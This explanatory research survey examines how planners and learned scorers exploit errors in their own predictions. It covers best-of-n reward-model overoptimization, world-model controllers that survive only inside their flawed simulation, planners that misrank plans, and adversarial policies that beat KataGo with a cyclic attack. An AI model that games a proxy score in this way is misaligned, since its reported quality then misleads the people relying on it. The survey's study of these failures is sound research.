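Overrated actions are a greater problem when a system learns only from a fixed log of past behavior, because it can't correct an estimate by trying the action. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty during training. The penalty lowers the estimated values of actions that the current policy favors, but the logged rewards counteract this for actions in the log. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the penalty therefore mostly affects actions missing from the log. Under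 mild conditions, the resulting estimates are a lower bound on the true values for the current policy.

This penalty gives low scores to good plans that nobody has tried. If no hospital in the records had let patients book a time slot for urgent care, the managers' scorer would rate that plan low even if it would halve the wait. The penalty also makes the quality of the log matter more. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behavior in the logs for two simulated walking and running tasks, and Conservative Q-Learning did worse as the random share rose. Part of that decline may come from having fewer expert examples.

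### Ranking many candidates with a learned reward

A reward model that ranks a language model's responses is also a direct scorer. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. The system doesn't use the scores for training, so all the overrating comes from picking the highest-scoring response.

In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how this choice affects quality. As in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model (6 billion parameters) served as the true standard for smaller ones (3 million to 3 billion). When the smaller models picked the responses, quality by the large model's standard first rose and then fell. The gain closely followed

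gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the responses from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 responses, the formula would put the return to zero at about 5 million, so the fall is slow. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

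Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, gave better results and less overoptimization. A larger language model gained less from selection but showed about as much overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve quality at a given divergence.

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), theory allows quality to improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, as well as rise and then fall. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for these patterns in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 responses per prompt whose correctness they could check. In 59 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was right at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With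 one reward model, correctness peaked at two candidates and fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others reduced correctness as soon as there was more than one candidate, and the largest loss was 17.1 points.

These results are weak evidence about larger searches. With 64 candidates, the highest-scoring one falls in the top 1 percent of scores about half the time, so errors in that 1 percent can ruin the planner's choice while barely affecting average accuracy. A sample of 32 responses rarely includes any of those errors.

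In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found large declines in accuracy with up to 512 candidates, using a small language model with 3 billion parameters and an open reward model from 2023. Accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3 percent to 71.5 percent on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 17.3 to 1.7 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains varied reasoning problems. Gui and colleagues saw no clear decline on GSM8K with four other reward models and up to 256 candidates, so the decline depends heavily on the scorer and perhaps on the language model.

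Yu and colleagues' remedy resembles the penalty on actions missing from a log. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are poor on unusual responses, so the system subtracts the prediction error from the reward score. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, it ended at 11.0 percent, but choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1 percent. The reward score was therefore making the choices worse on that benchmark, and the penalty only reduced the harm.

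The same problem occurs when engineers rank designs with a learned scorer. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) used three design tasks for which they had the real result for every candidate, such as the accuracy of each of 15,625 neural network architectures. In one task, two linear scorers built the same way overrated 24.7 and 25.2 percent of random candidates by more than the allowed margin. When each scorer was used to choose the best of 1,000 candidates, one never overrated the chosen candidate and the other always did. In another task, a scorer trained only on the worse half of the designs predicted a result of 0.43, but the actual result was 0.34.

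Searching more candidates didn't always make overrating more common. Some random forests and nearest-neighbor scorers overrated up to a third of random candidates but almost none of their picks from large pools. This is plausible because these methods average results they have already seen, so their predictions can't exceed the best of those results, whereas a linear scorer's predictions have no such limit.

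Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a scorer will work in a search. On the architecture task, R², a standard measure of accuracy, had a rank correlation as low as 0.33 with the quality lost by trusting the scorer. Ma and Zhao instead propose repeatedly letting the scorer choose from a random pool, then measuring the true quality of its choice and of one new random candidate. With 120 rounds, this test's rank correlation with the lost quality was between 0.80 and 0.94 across their tasks.

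### Finding the cause of a bad score

Tests like these can show that a direct scorer is unreliable, but not whether the error lies in its implicit forecast of a plan's consequences or in the value it gives them. If the hospital's direct scorer gives double shifts −25, the score may reflect a forecast of a 25-minute wait, or a forecast of 55 minutes plus 30 points added because administrators like to see full shifts. If both explanations also imply the same score for every other plan, scoring more plans can't show which is right. This matters because fixing a wrong forecast requires records of how tired nurses work, while fixing a wrong valuation requires better ratings.

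A measurable training target, such as DQN's reward, solves only part of the problem. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's forecasts with the rewards it collected, which showed how large the errors were but not what caused them. The network may have been too inflexible, had too few samples, or inherited the error from its forecast for a later state.

Even careful experiments can leave it unclear why a reward model trained on people's preferences goes wrong. Gui and colleagues had one reward model rank the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given both question and answer, correctness showed no clear decline as the number of candidates grew. When it was given only the answer, correctness peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Removing the question had also changed the usual conversation format, and that change, rather than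 the missing question, may have caused the drop, because the clear decline disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the format.

The managers could try to tell the two kinds of error apart by including the outcome in the plan's description. They might ask the scorer to score "double shifts, after which patients wait 55 minutes". A score near −55 would suggest that the scorer values waits correctly and that its original mistake was about the plan's consequences. This works only if the scorer accepts such descriptions and takes the stated outcome as given, which it may never have learned to do.

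### MuZero's model predicts only what the score needs

Some planners use a world model that doesn't have to describe the world accurately. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with internal codes, as TD-MPC2 does. From each code it predicts the reward, the return and the probability of each move. In training, MuZero runs its model forward several steps and compares only these three predictions with their targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the step from one code to the next has no target of its own.

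The codes can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect the score, and they don't have to resemble a board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training as a search for a value-equivalent model, which gives the right value to every policy in some chosen set even if it gets everything else wrong. A model that was value-equivalent for all deterministic policies would be enough for perfect planning.

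*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that trained models fall well short of this. The study trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence would really earn. Predictions were accurate for a step or two but got worse over longer sequences, even when the actions followed the agent's own policy. Errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the agents learned later, so a deeper search with those models would not have found them.

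MuZero's search normally stays close to familiar moves. At each point in the search, it tries the move with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c × π(a | z) × √N / (1 + n)

where z is the internal code, Q is the estimated value of move a, π is the move prior (the network's probability for that move), N is the number of tries so far from this position, n is the number for this move, and c is about 1.25. After 100 tries, an untried move with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 6.3, while one with a prior of 0.001 gets about 0.013. The search rarely explores the second move, and its value is also the one the model is more likely to get wrong.

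To test the prior's effect, He and colleagues replaced it with equal probabilities for all moves. They also replaced the return estimates at the end of each simulation with random play inside the model, so that the results depended mainly on the model. Without the prior, search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout, and worked only partly in the pole task. With the prior, search improved on the network's own move choices in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout. In the pole task, they confirmed that the prior led the search to sequences with smaller errors.

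The prior protects MuZero much as a penalty on unfamiliar actions would, and it has a similar drawback, since the search tends to miss good plans that differ greatly from what the agent already does. MuZero is only partly easier to diagnose than a direct scorer. Engineers can compare each predicted reward with the real one to find the step where the forecast went wrong. But if they encode the real next position and compare it with the predicted code, a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because MuZero wasn't trained to make the two agree.

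### Semantic World Models predict answers about the outcome

A planner can also predict a few facts about an outcome without predicting the whole of it. Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, adapted a model that answers questions about images so that it answers questions about the future. It receives the current camera image, a sequence of robot actions and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the red block will be touching the blue one. The score for a plan is

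score = W₁P₁ + W₂P₂ + … + WₖPₖ

where each P is the probability the model gives to the desired answer and each W is a weight that the designers choose.

On two sets of simulated tasks, the answers were right 93 and 97 percent of the time, and about 88 percent of the time with new block combinations or backgrounds. The planner took actions proposed by a separate trained policy and adjusted them to raise the score. This increased the average success rate from 14 to 82 percent on one set of tasks and from 45 to 76 percent on the other. But the accuracy figures come from expert action sequences, so they don't show how often the answers are right for the sequences the search selects, where errors that raise the score are most likely.

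This design separates forecasts from values. Suppose the hospital's planner uses the model to predict only whether the recorded wait will fall below 30 minutes. For double shifts, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, but the recorded wait turns out to be 55 minutes. One failure at 0.9 could be bad luck, but repeated failures would point to bad forecasts. For the plan to stop recording arrivals, the model also predicts "yes", and the recorded wait does fall below 30 minutes. Because that forecast was correct, the managers know that the fault lies in their questions or weights, and they can add a question about whether the hospital will still record every arrival.

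The check covers only what the designers thought to ask. If no question mentions staff resignations, the planner neither forecasts them nor counts them in the score, so half the nurses could leave even if every answer is right. Berg and colleagues' version also needs people to write the questions and set the weights for each task. It learned its answers from exact object positions in the simulator, which a real robot would not have.

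## When do planners exploit errors in their predictions?

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a controller for a video game inside a learned copy of the game, and the controller learned a way to survive that worked only in the copy. Monsters in the game shoot fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train the copy, a world model that predicts the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player dies. Then they searched for a controller that survived as long as possible in the world model's predictions.

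In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some simulated games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which no movement does in the real game. The controller also received the world model's internal state as an input, which made it easier for the search to find movements for which the model's predictions were favorable but wrong.

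Ha and Schmidhuber used randomness to discourage controllers from exploiting errors in their world model. The model gives probabilities for what comes next, and a temperature setting controls how randomly it picks among the possibilities. The table shows how long controllers survived on average after training at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned copy | Steps survived in the real game |
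|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers from the two lowest temperatures did no better in the real game than random play, which survives 210 steps. But at 0.10, the monsters in the copy never fired, whatever the controller did. That error raised every controller's score without favoring any of them, so it was not exploitation as defined above. The vanishing fireballs did allow exploitation, because they favored controllers that moved in a particular way.

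Raising the temperature adds randomness, which makes such tricks less reliable, but too much makes the copy too hard to learn from. Scores in the copy fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to pick the best temperature. The researchers found that 1.15 was best only by running the controllers in the real game.

### Errors away from the data and over long simulations

A world model learns from recorded actions and their outcomes, so its training doesn't correct its predictions for actions missing from the recordings. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measured the effect on Push-T, a block-pushing task. A model trained only on demonstrations and one also trained on randomly altered actions predicted the outcomes of the demonstrators' own actions about equally well. Over ten steps of random actions, however, the first model's typical error in the block's position was 14.8 pixels,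 while the second's was 7.1. A planner has to compare many actions that no demonstrator chose, so it is exposed to these larger errors.

Long simulations add to the problem because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 and multiplies the existing error by 1.2. The total error is 7.4 after five steps and 187 after 20. If each step instead multiplies the existing error by 0.8, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 5. The danger of a long simulation therefore depends on whether the system amplifies small differences. In the grid world of Wang, Fan and Huang, errors in the predicted position did no harm until they were large enough to put the agent in the wrong cell. Success then collapsed, and deeper simulations made a collapse more likely.

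One remedy is to lower a plan's score when its outcome is hard to predict. Engineers can train several world models on the same data from different random starting points, which together form an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty:

score = (average of the models' scores) − λ × (standard deviation of the models' scores)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three world models predict waits of 39, 40 and 41 minutes if the hospital hires staff, and 20, 25 and 48 minutes if it uses double shifts. Double shifts have the better average, at 31 minutes against 40. With λ = 1, however, they score −43.2 and hiring scores −40.8, so the planner hires staff.

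The penalty works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If no hospital in the records ran double shifts for more than a month, all three models may extend the same early trend and agree on 25 minutes. Ha and Schmidhuber thought uncertainty estimates help somewhat but don't fully solve the problem. The penalty also lowers the scores of good plans that nobody has tried, as Conservative Q-Learning does for a direct scorer.

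Another remedy is to keep simulations short, but the planner then needs some other way to judge what happens afterward. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, studied planners for a simulated robot arm that look five steps ahead and score a plan by how close it gets to a target. They replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which made every prediction correct. Success still fell from 92 to 41 percent when they moved the target from five steps away to 20. The learned model reached 40 percent at that distance, so prediction errors explained little of the failure there. A good plan may first have to move away from the target, for example to get the gripper into position, and these planners would give it a poor score.

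Longer simulations worked better in that study despite their larger errors. For distant goals, planners that used short simulations succeeded in 30 percent of episodes, even when they could replan. Simulating as far as the goal raised this to 47 percent. Using nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76 percent, but this requires someone who already knows how to do the task.

### Did the planner miss the good plan or misjudge it?

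A plan can fail without the planner having exploited an error, because the search may never have tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues used three measurements to tell these cases apart in DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. They call a plan's predicted distance from the goal image its cost. For each task, they took 30 steps from a recorded demonstration and used the result as the goal, so they knew one sequence of actions that reached it.

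They began with 64 Push-T tasks, using DINO-WM, and executed 900 of the 9,000 candidates that the planner's search had considered for each task in the simulator. The lowest-cost candidate failed on 20 tasks. On 17 of those 20, none of the 900 succeeded, so choosing a different one of them would not have helped.

Then they computed the planner's cost for the known solution. In those 17 failures, it was lower than that of any of the 900 candidates. The planner would have ranked the known solution first if the search had found it, so these were search failures. In the other three, the planner had tried a successful candidate but ranked a bad one above it.

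The pattern held on 96 Push-T tasks from recordings that neither world model had trained on. Search failures made up 29 of the 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of the 28 with JEPA-WM. Metaworld, where a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening doors and turning taps, gave the opposite result. The planner failed 67 of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and 85 with JEPA-WM, and none of these was a search failure. In each one, the search found a candidate plan that scored at least as well as the known solution.

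Jia and colleagues recomputed the cost of executed Metaworld plans using their real outcomes instead of the predicted ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.94 with real outcomes and 0.54 with predicted ones, where 0.5 is chance. Among pairs of plans for the same task, the successful plan had the lower cost 98 percent of the time with real outcomes but only 25 percent with predicted ones. The 25 percent is below chance, probably because the comparison includes plans that the search had selected for their low predicted cost.

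Prediction errors contributed to the failures by making the known solution look worse than it was and the planner's choices look better. The known solution's real outcome has a cost of 0, but its predicted outcome had a cost of 0.58. The planner's choices had a predicted cost of 0.32. In the failures, the real cost of the chosen plan was typically 2.3 times the predicted cost.

Jia and colleagues call the Metaworld cases "scoring failures", a name that can mislead because the rule for scoring outcomes worked well on real outcomes. The planner exploited prediction errors in the outcomes the rule was given to score. A bad outcome score could also produce a scoring failure.

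The method needs a known solution for every task it diagnoses, so it suits test tasks better than new problems. A search failure shows only that the planner would have ranked one good plan first, not that more search would succeed.

### Larger searches and less precise models

A larger search should help a planner that is missing good plans, but if the planner is exploiting errors in its predictions, the search should mainly find plans that only look better. When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger, successes on the 96 Push-T tasks rose from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM. With JEPA-WM, they rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

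On Push-T, the real cost tended to fall more on tasks where the predicted cost fell more, with rank correlations of 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM. On Metaworld the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02, so a larger drop in predicted cost did not indicate a larger drop in real cost. The larger search mostly wasted computation there but did little harm, which is plausible because the selected plan's error grows slowly with the number of candidates.

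More candidates did lower success where the world model ranked them least accurately. In a separate test, DINO-WM chose among segments of recorded demonstrations. As the number of segments to choose from grew to 30, success fell from 42 to 32 percent on the Metaworld tasks where it ranked them least accurately, and rose from 47 to 63 percent on the tasks where it ranked them most accurately.

The researchers then kept Push-T and its planner fixed and made only the world model worse by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The table shows what share of the failures on 32 tasks involved the planner misranking plans, and the number of successes on 96 new tasks when the search started from demonstrations.

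| Precision | DINO-WM: misranking share | DINO-WM: successes | JEPA-WM: misranking share | JEPA-WM: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Only the world model changed, so the task alone does not determine the type of failure. Doubling the distance to the goal also changed the mix of failures for DINO-WM, where misranking rose from 3 of 20 failures to 13 of 25. But with JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures at the longer distance were still search failures.

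Jia and colleagues also tested a way to keep plans close to demonstrations, by retrieving recorded segments in which the robot starts and ends in roughly the right positions. The planner can start its search from these segments, or the robot can execute the average of the 30 nearest ones without using a world model. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, executing the average solved 127, while searches that started from demonstrations solved 100 with DINO-WM and 102 with JEPA-WM. Using the world model to choose among the 30 segments solved at most 87. On Push-T, where the planner rarely misranked plans, executing the average solved only 44 of 96 tasks, while the searches solved 80 and 79.

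The remedy depends on having many relevant demonstrations and knowing where the robot's hand should end up. When the lookup used only the starting position, the average solved 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. Much of the average's advantage over the search came from cases where the search moved the object to the right place but left the hand in the wrong place.

### Which repair helps?

Pandya replaced parts of a Push-T planner with the simulator, one at a time. In that planner, a trained policy proposes actions, the search tries variations on them, and a learned world model predicts their outcomes. Using the simulator's predictions to score candidate actions raised coverage, the largest share of the target that the block covers, by 12.2 percentage points. Using the simulator to improve the proposals did not detectably improve coverage.

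The errors could make planning worse than using the policy alone. With the world model trained only on demonstrations, the planner covered 43.8 percent of the target, while the policy alone covered 72.1 percent. Adding altered actions to the training data raised the planner's coverage to 78.4 percent. Even then, the world model predicted 10.9 pixels of progress for the chosen plans, but the actual progress was 1.2 pixels.

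These results differ from Jia and colleagues' finding that Push-T failures came mostly from search. Pandya's world model was much smaller and learned from only 206 demonstrations, so it probably made larger errors. The planner also tried just 256 variations per decision, all close to the policy's proposal or an earlier plan.

Zhang and Li found that using real outcomes instead of predictions helped little on a Metaworld task. Their shortfall measure, which is 1 for a random pick, fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. However, none of the planner's candidates reached the goal within the simulated steps, whereas Jia and colleagues chose goals that a plan could reach. When no plan reaches the goal, even a planner with perfect predictions can only compare partial progress, and distance may measure that poorly. Zhang and Li also trained two new scoring functions that ranked fixed sets of candidates better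 than the original did, but neither raised the planner's success rate.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, looked at which part of a prediction error matters. They split the error for a set of candidate plans into a shared part, which is the average error across the plans, and the part that differs between plans. An error that changes every plan's score equally doesn't affect the choice, but a shared error in the predicted outcomes can. Suppose the hospital wants 85 percent of its beds full. Plan A would fill 88 percent and plan B 80 percent, so A is closer. If the world model overestimates both by 4 points, it predicts 92 and 84, and the planner picks B. When the cost is the squared distance to a goal, a shared error d changes the difference in cost between plans i and j by

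2d · (pᵢ − pⱼ)

where p is a plan's predicted outcome. In the example, this is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, enough to turn A's advantage of 16 into a disadvantage of 48.

Min and colleagues tested four types of world model on four tasks. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the error shared across plans was larger than the error that differed between them. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences gave better rankings and better top candidates than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with a different world model, LeWM, the result was reversed on two tasks, Push-T and an arm-reaching task. An engineer therefore can't tell from the size of an error whether fixing it will improve the planner's choices.

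For LeWM, replacing predicted outcomes with real ones raised the rank correlation between cost and physical error from 0.19 to 0.63 on Push-T and from 0.46 to 0.98 on the reaching task. On a cube-moving task, the cost was uninformative even with real outcomes, so better predictions could not have helped. Of 72 training runs with different objectives, some improved the predicted differences between actions, but none clearly improved planning success further.

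### Replanning

Replanning lets a planner recover from some of its errors. In Zhang and Li's maze task, JEPA-WM's success rose from 77.1 percent with a single plan to 91.0 percent with replanning. With a much smaller search, it rose from 61.8 to 89.6 percent. On Push-T with the large search, replanning added only 0.7 percentage points.

A planner can therefore succeed often while choosing poorly among its candidates. With the small search, at least one of the final maze candidates succeeded in 90.3 percent of episodes, but the top-ranked one succeeded in only 56.2 percent. With the large search, the top-ranked candidate succeeded in 75.7 percent of episodes, no better than the 76.9 percent for a random candidate from the same final batch.

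Replanning doesn't remove the error from the world model. If the model predicts that a missed cube will stick to the robot's arm, the planner may choose the same grasp again after it fails. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. After two months of double shifts, the hospital's managers can change the plan, but the nurses who resigned may not come back.

Replanning can introduce its own mismatch, because the planner often scores the end of a long plan but executes only the beginning. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that this mismatch can make a usable world model look bad. They fixed the planner on Push-T and a navigation task by scoring the predicted state at the point where execution stops.

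### Training the world model against the search

Some planners improve a plan by following the gradient of its predicted cost. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with the kind of sampling search that Jia and colleagues studied. On a maze task, the gradient method kept lowering the predicted cost while the plans failed in the simulator, so the gap between real and predicted cost grew. The sampling search showed almost no gap.

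Sampling doesn't always stop a planner from exploiting errors, though, since the planners that did so on Metaworld also used it. Even in the maze, Zhang and Li found that a sampling planner often misranked its final candidates because of prediction errors. A small average gap doesn't show that the world model can rank similar plans correctly.

Agrawal and colleagues first tried to repair the world model by executing the planner's plans in the simulator, adding the real outcomes to the training data and training the model further. Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested a similar cycle for harder tasks. With gradient planning, this retraining raised success in the maze from 68 to 88 percent but changed nothing on Push-T, at 76 percent, or on Wall, a task of steering through a door, at 80 percent. It also did not shrink the gap between real and predicted cost. The researchers concluded that missing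 data was not necessarily the cause. They pointed instead to predictions that change erratically with small changes in the actions, which create false low points in the cost.

Adversarial training worked better. For each recorded step, the researchers changed the state and action slightly in the direction that most increased the prediction error. They trained the world model to predict the original outcome from these altered inputs, which made its predictions change more smoothly. Success with gradient planning rose to 98 percent in the maze, 92 percent on Push-T and 96 percent on Wall. Across six simulated tasks, gradient planning matched or beat the sampling search on five and came within a point on the sixth, and it took about a tenth of the time. The method needs no simulator during training.

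This training assumes that slightly different actions have the same outcome, which isn't always true. A gripper that closes one centimeter to the side may miss the cube. Large changes to the actions made planning worse in the researchers' tests, and they have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, instead train the world model to tell similar actions apart. They start with a recorded action and its outcome, then follow the gradient to a nearby action whose predicted outcome is even closer to the recorded one. When they execute these nearby actions in a simulator, the results are farther from the recorded outcome. A planner with that outcome as its goal would therefore have picked the worse action.

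Their method penalizes the model when these alternatives have a lower average prediction error than the recorded actions. Adding it to one existing world model raised success from 82.0 to 95.8 percent on a strict version of a two-room navigation task, but only from 81.4 to 84.4 percent on Push-T. Training covers only misleading actions close to recorded ones, so it may miss errors that a wide search would find farther away.

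### Language-model agents that learn from predicted results

An AI agent can also exploit prediction errors when developers train it on the predictions. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to write machine-learning programs for data-science competitions. In ordinary training, the agent writes several programs for a task, the developers run them, and training reinforces the programs that score above the group's average. Running the programs takes most of the computing time, so the researchers used a second copy of the language model to predict each program's score and used that prediction as the reward.

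The table shows the agents' average leaderboard percentile on competitions they had not trained on. The smaller agent has 4 billion parameters and the larger one has 9 billion.

| Rewards in training | Smaller agent | GPU-hours | Larger agent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | – | 9.6 | – |
| Real results | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predicted results | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
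| Predicted results, corrected with some real ones | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

Predicted results alone brought most of the improvement, but less than real results did. This gap doesn't prove that the agents exploited errors in the predictions, since random errors in the rewards also make training less effective. Yang and colleagues separate the two effects in theory. Their bound on how far the agent ends up from the best possible score includes a term proportional to B², where B is the largest systematic error in the predicted scores. Neither more training nor a smaller step size reduces this term.

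For the corrected version, the researchers ran the programs in about 10 percent of the groups and used the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. They updated the curve throughout training and gave real results more weight when the predictions were less reliable. Mixing real and predicted rewards without these corrections gave 13.5 and 16.8, below training on real results alone.

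In a test with a robot-arm agent, predicted rewards raised the success rate slightly more than real ones did. It rose from 37.4 percent to 39.2 percent with predicted rewards, 38.3 percent with real ones and 41.2 percent with both. The agent had more to learn from the predicted rewards because they measured the robot's progress at eight points during each attempt, while the real reward recorded only success or failure at the end.

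The correction can't reverse the order of two programs, because the fitted curve never turns a higher predicted score into a lower corrected one. If the world model scores programs with an elaborate but useless step above better ones, those programs will still rank at least as high after correction in every group that relies on predictions. The agent can learn to drop the step only from groups whose programs the researchers run.

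## When do planners exploit errors in how outcomes are valued?

A planner can predict perfectly and still choose an overrated plan. If it simulates only the beginning of a plan, the error may be in its estimate of the return from the rest. If it predicts the whole outcome, the error must be in the outcome score.

A wrong return estimate will eventually differ from the rewards the system collects, because the estimate is partly a forecast. An error in how the system scores outcomes doesn't produce this mismatch, because the system uses the same score to measure its results.

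### Go programs misjudge positions they can simulate exactly

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The rules determine exactly what each move does to the board, so a Go program doesn't need a learned world model. KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, simulates possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from the positions it reaches. It scores finished games correctly, as wins or losses under the rules, but it can rarely simulate a game to the end, so its choices depend on the network's estimates.

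KataGo has to predict its opponent's replies, which it does by modeling the opponent as a player much like itself. This is fairly safe if the return estimates are right, because a weaker reply than predicted can only help KataGo.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo (the victim) and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Its training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

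The adversary learned a strategy called a cyclic attack. It leads the victim to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. A human player would see the danger and capture the small group first. The victim's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

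With 4,096 visits per move (roughly, positions added to its search), KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97 percent of games. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games.

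Here an opponent does most of the exploiting. KataGo's search does choose moves because its network overrates the resulting positions, but players had used KataGo for years without anyone reporting this weakness. The adversary learned in training to find such positions and steer the game toward them. The win rates therefore show how badly the return estimates fail when an opponent searches for their worst errors, but not how often KataGo's own search would encounter those errors in ordinary play.

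An earlier adversary relied on an error that search can correct more easily. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. Two passes in a row end the game, so a planner that simulates both passes reaches a final position, where it can calculate the exact result from the rules instead of estimating it. The error behind the cyclic attack is harder for search to correct, probably because the capture comes many moves after the decisive mistake.

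### Three defenses for Go programs

KataGo's developer responded to the cyclic attack by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions, at first 0.08 percent. Networks trained this way defended well against the original adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries that beat them, including one that won 56 percent of games against a May 2024 network with 65,536 visits. They also found a different attack that gets a December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, and it won 91 percent of games against that network at 512 visits.

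In another defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. The final network rarely lost to adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used for the defense, won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defense also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the starting network beat the final one in 66 percent of games.

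KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The researchers also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. An adversary still won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits, so convolution is not the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself that share its weaknesses and so don't exploit its mistakes.

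More search helped KataGo against every adversary in the table. Each adversary had trained against the version of KataGo it faced. The figures for the 2022 and May 2023 networks come from Wang and colleagues.

| KataGo version | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defense | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
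| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024, trained on cyclic positions | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |

A deeper search replaces part of the return estimate with exact simulation, so it is more likely to reach the capture. But using 16 times more search lowered the adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network only from 75 to 56 percent. One likely reason is that KataGo's search, like MuZero's, rarely explores moves that its network gives a low probability, and the capturing move may be one of them.

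### Why search made MR.Q worse

Search can also cause errors in return estimates when there is no opponent. MR.Q, a system for controlling simulated robots, learns a world model but doesn't normally plan with it. Training the model improves the internal representations MR.Q uses to estimate returns, and a separate policy network chooses the actions. When Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's three-step search, MR.Q's average score on Gym, a set of five simulated movement tasks, fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the score of an older method.

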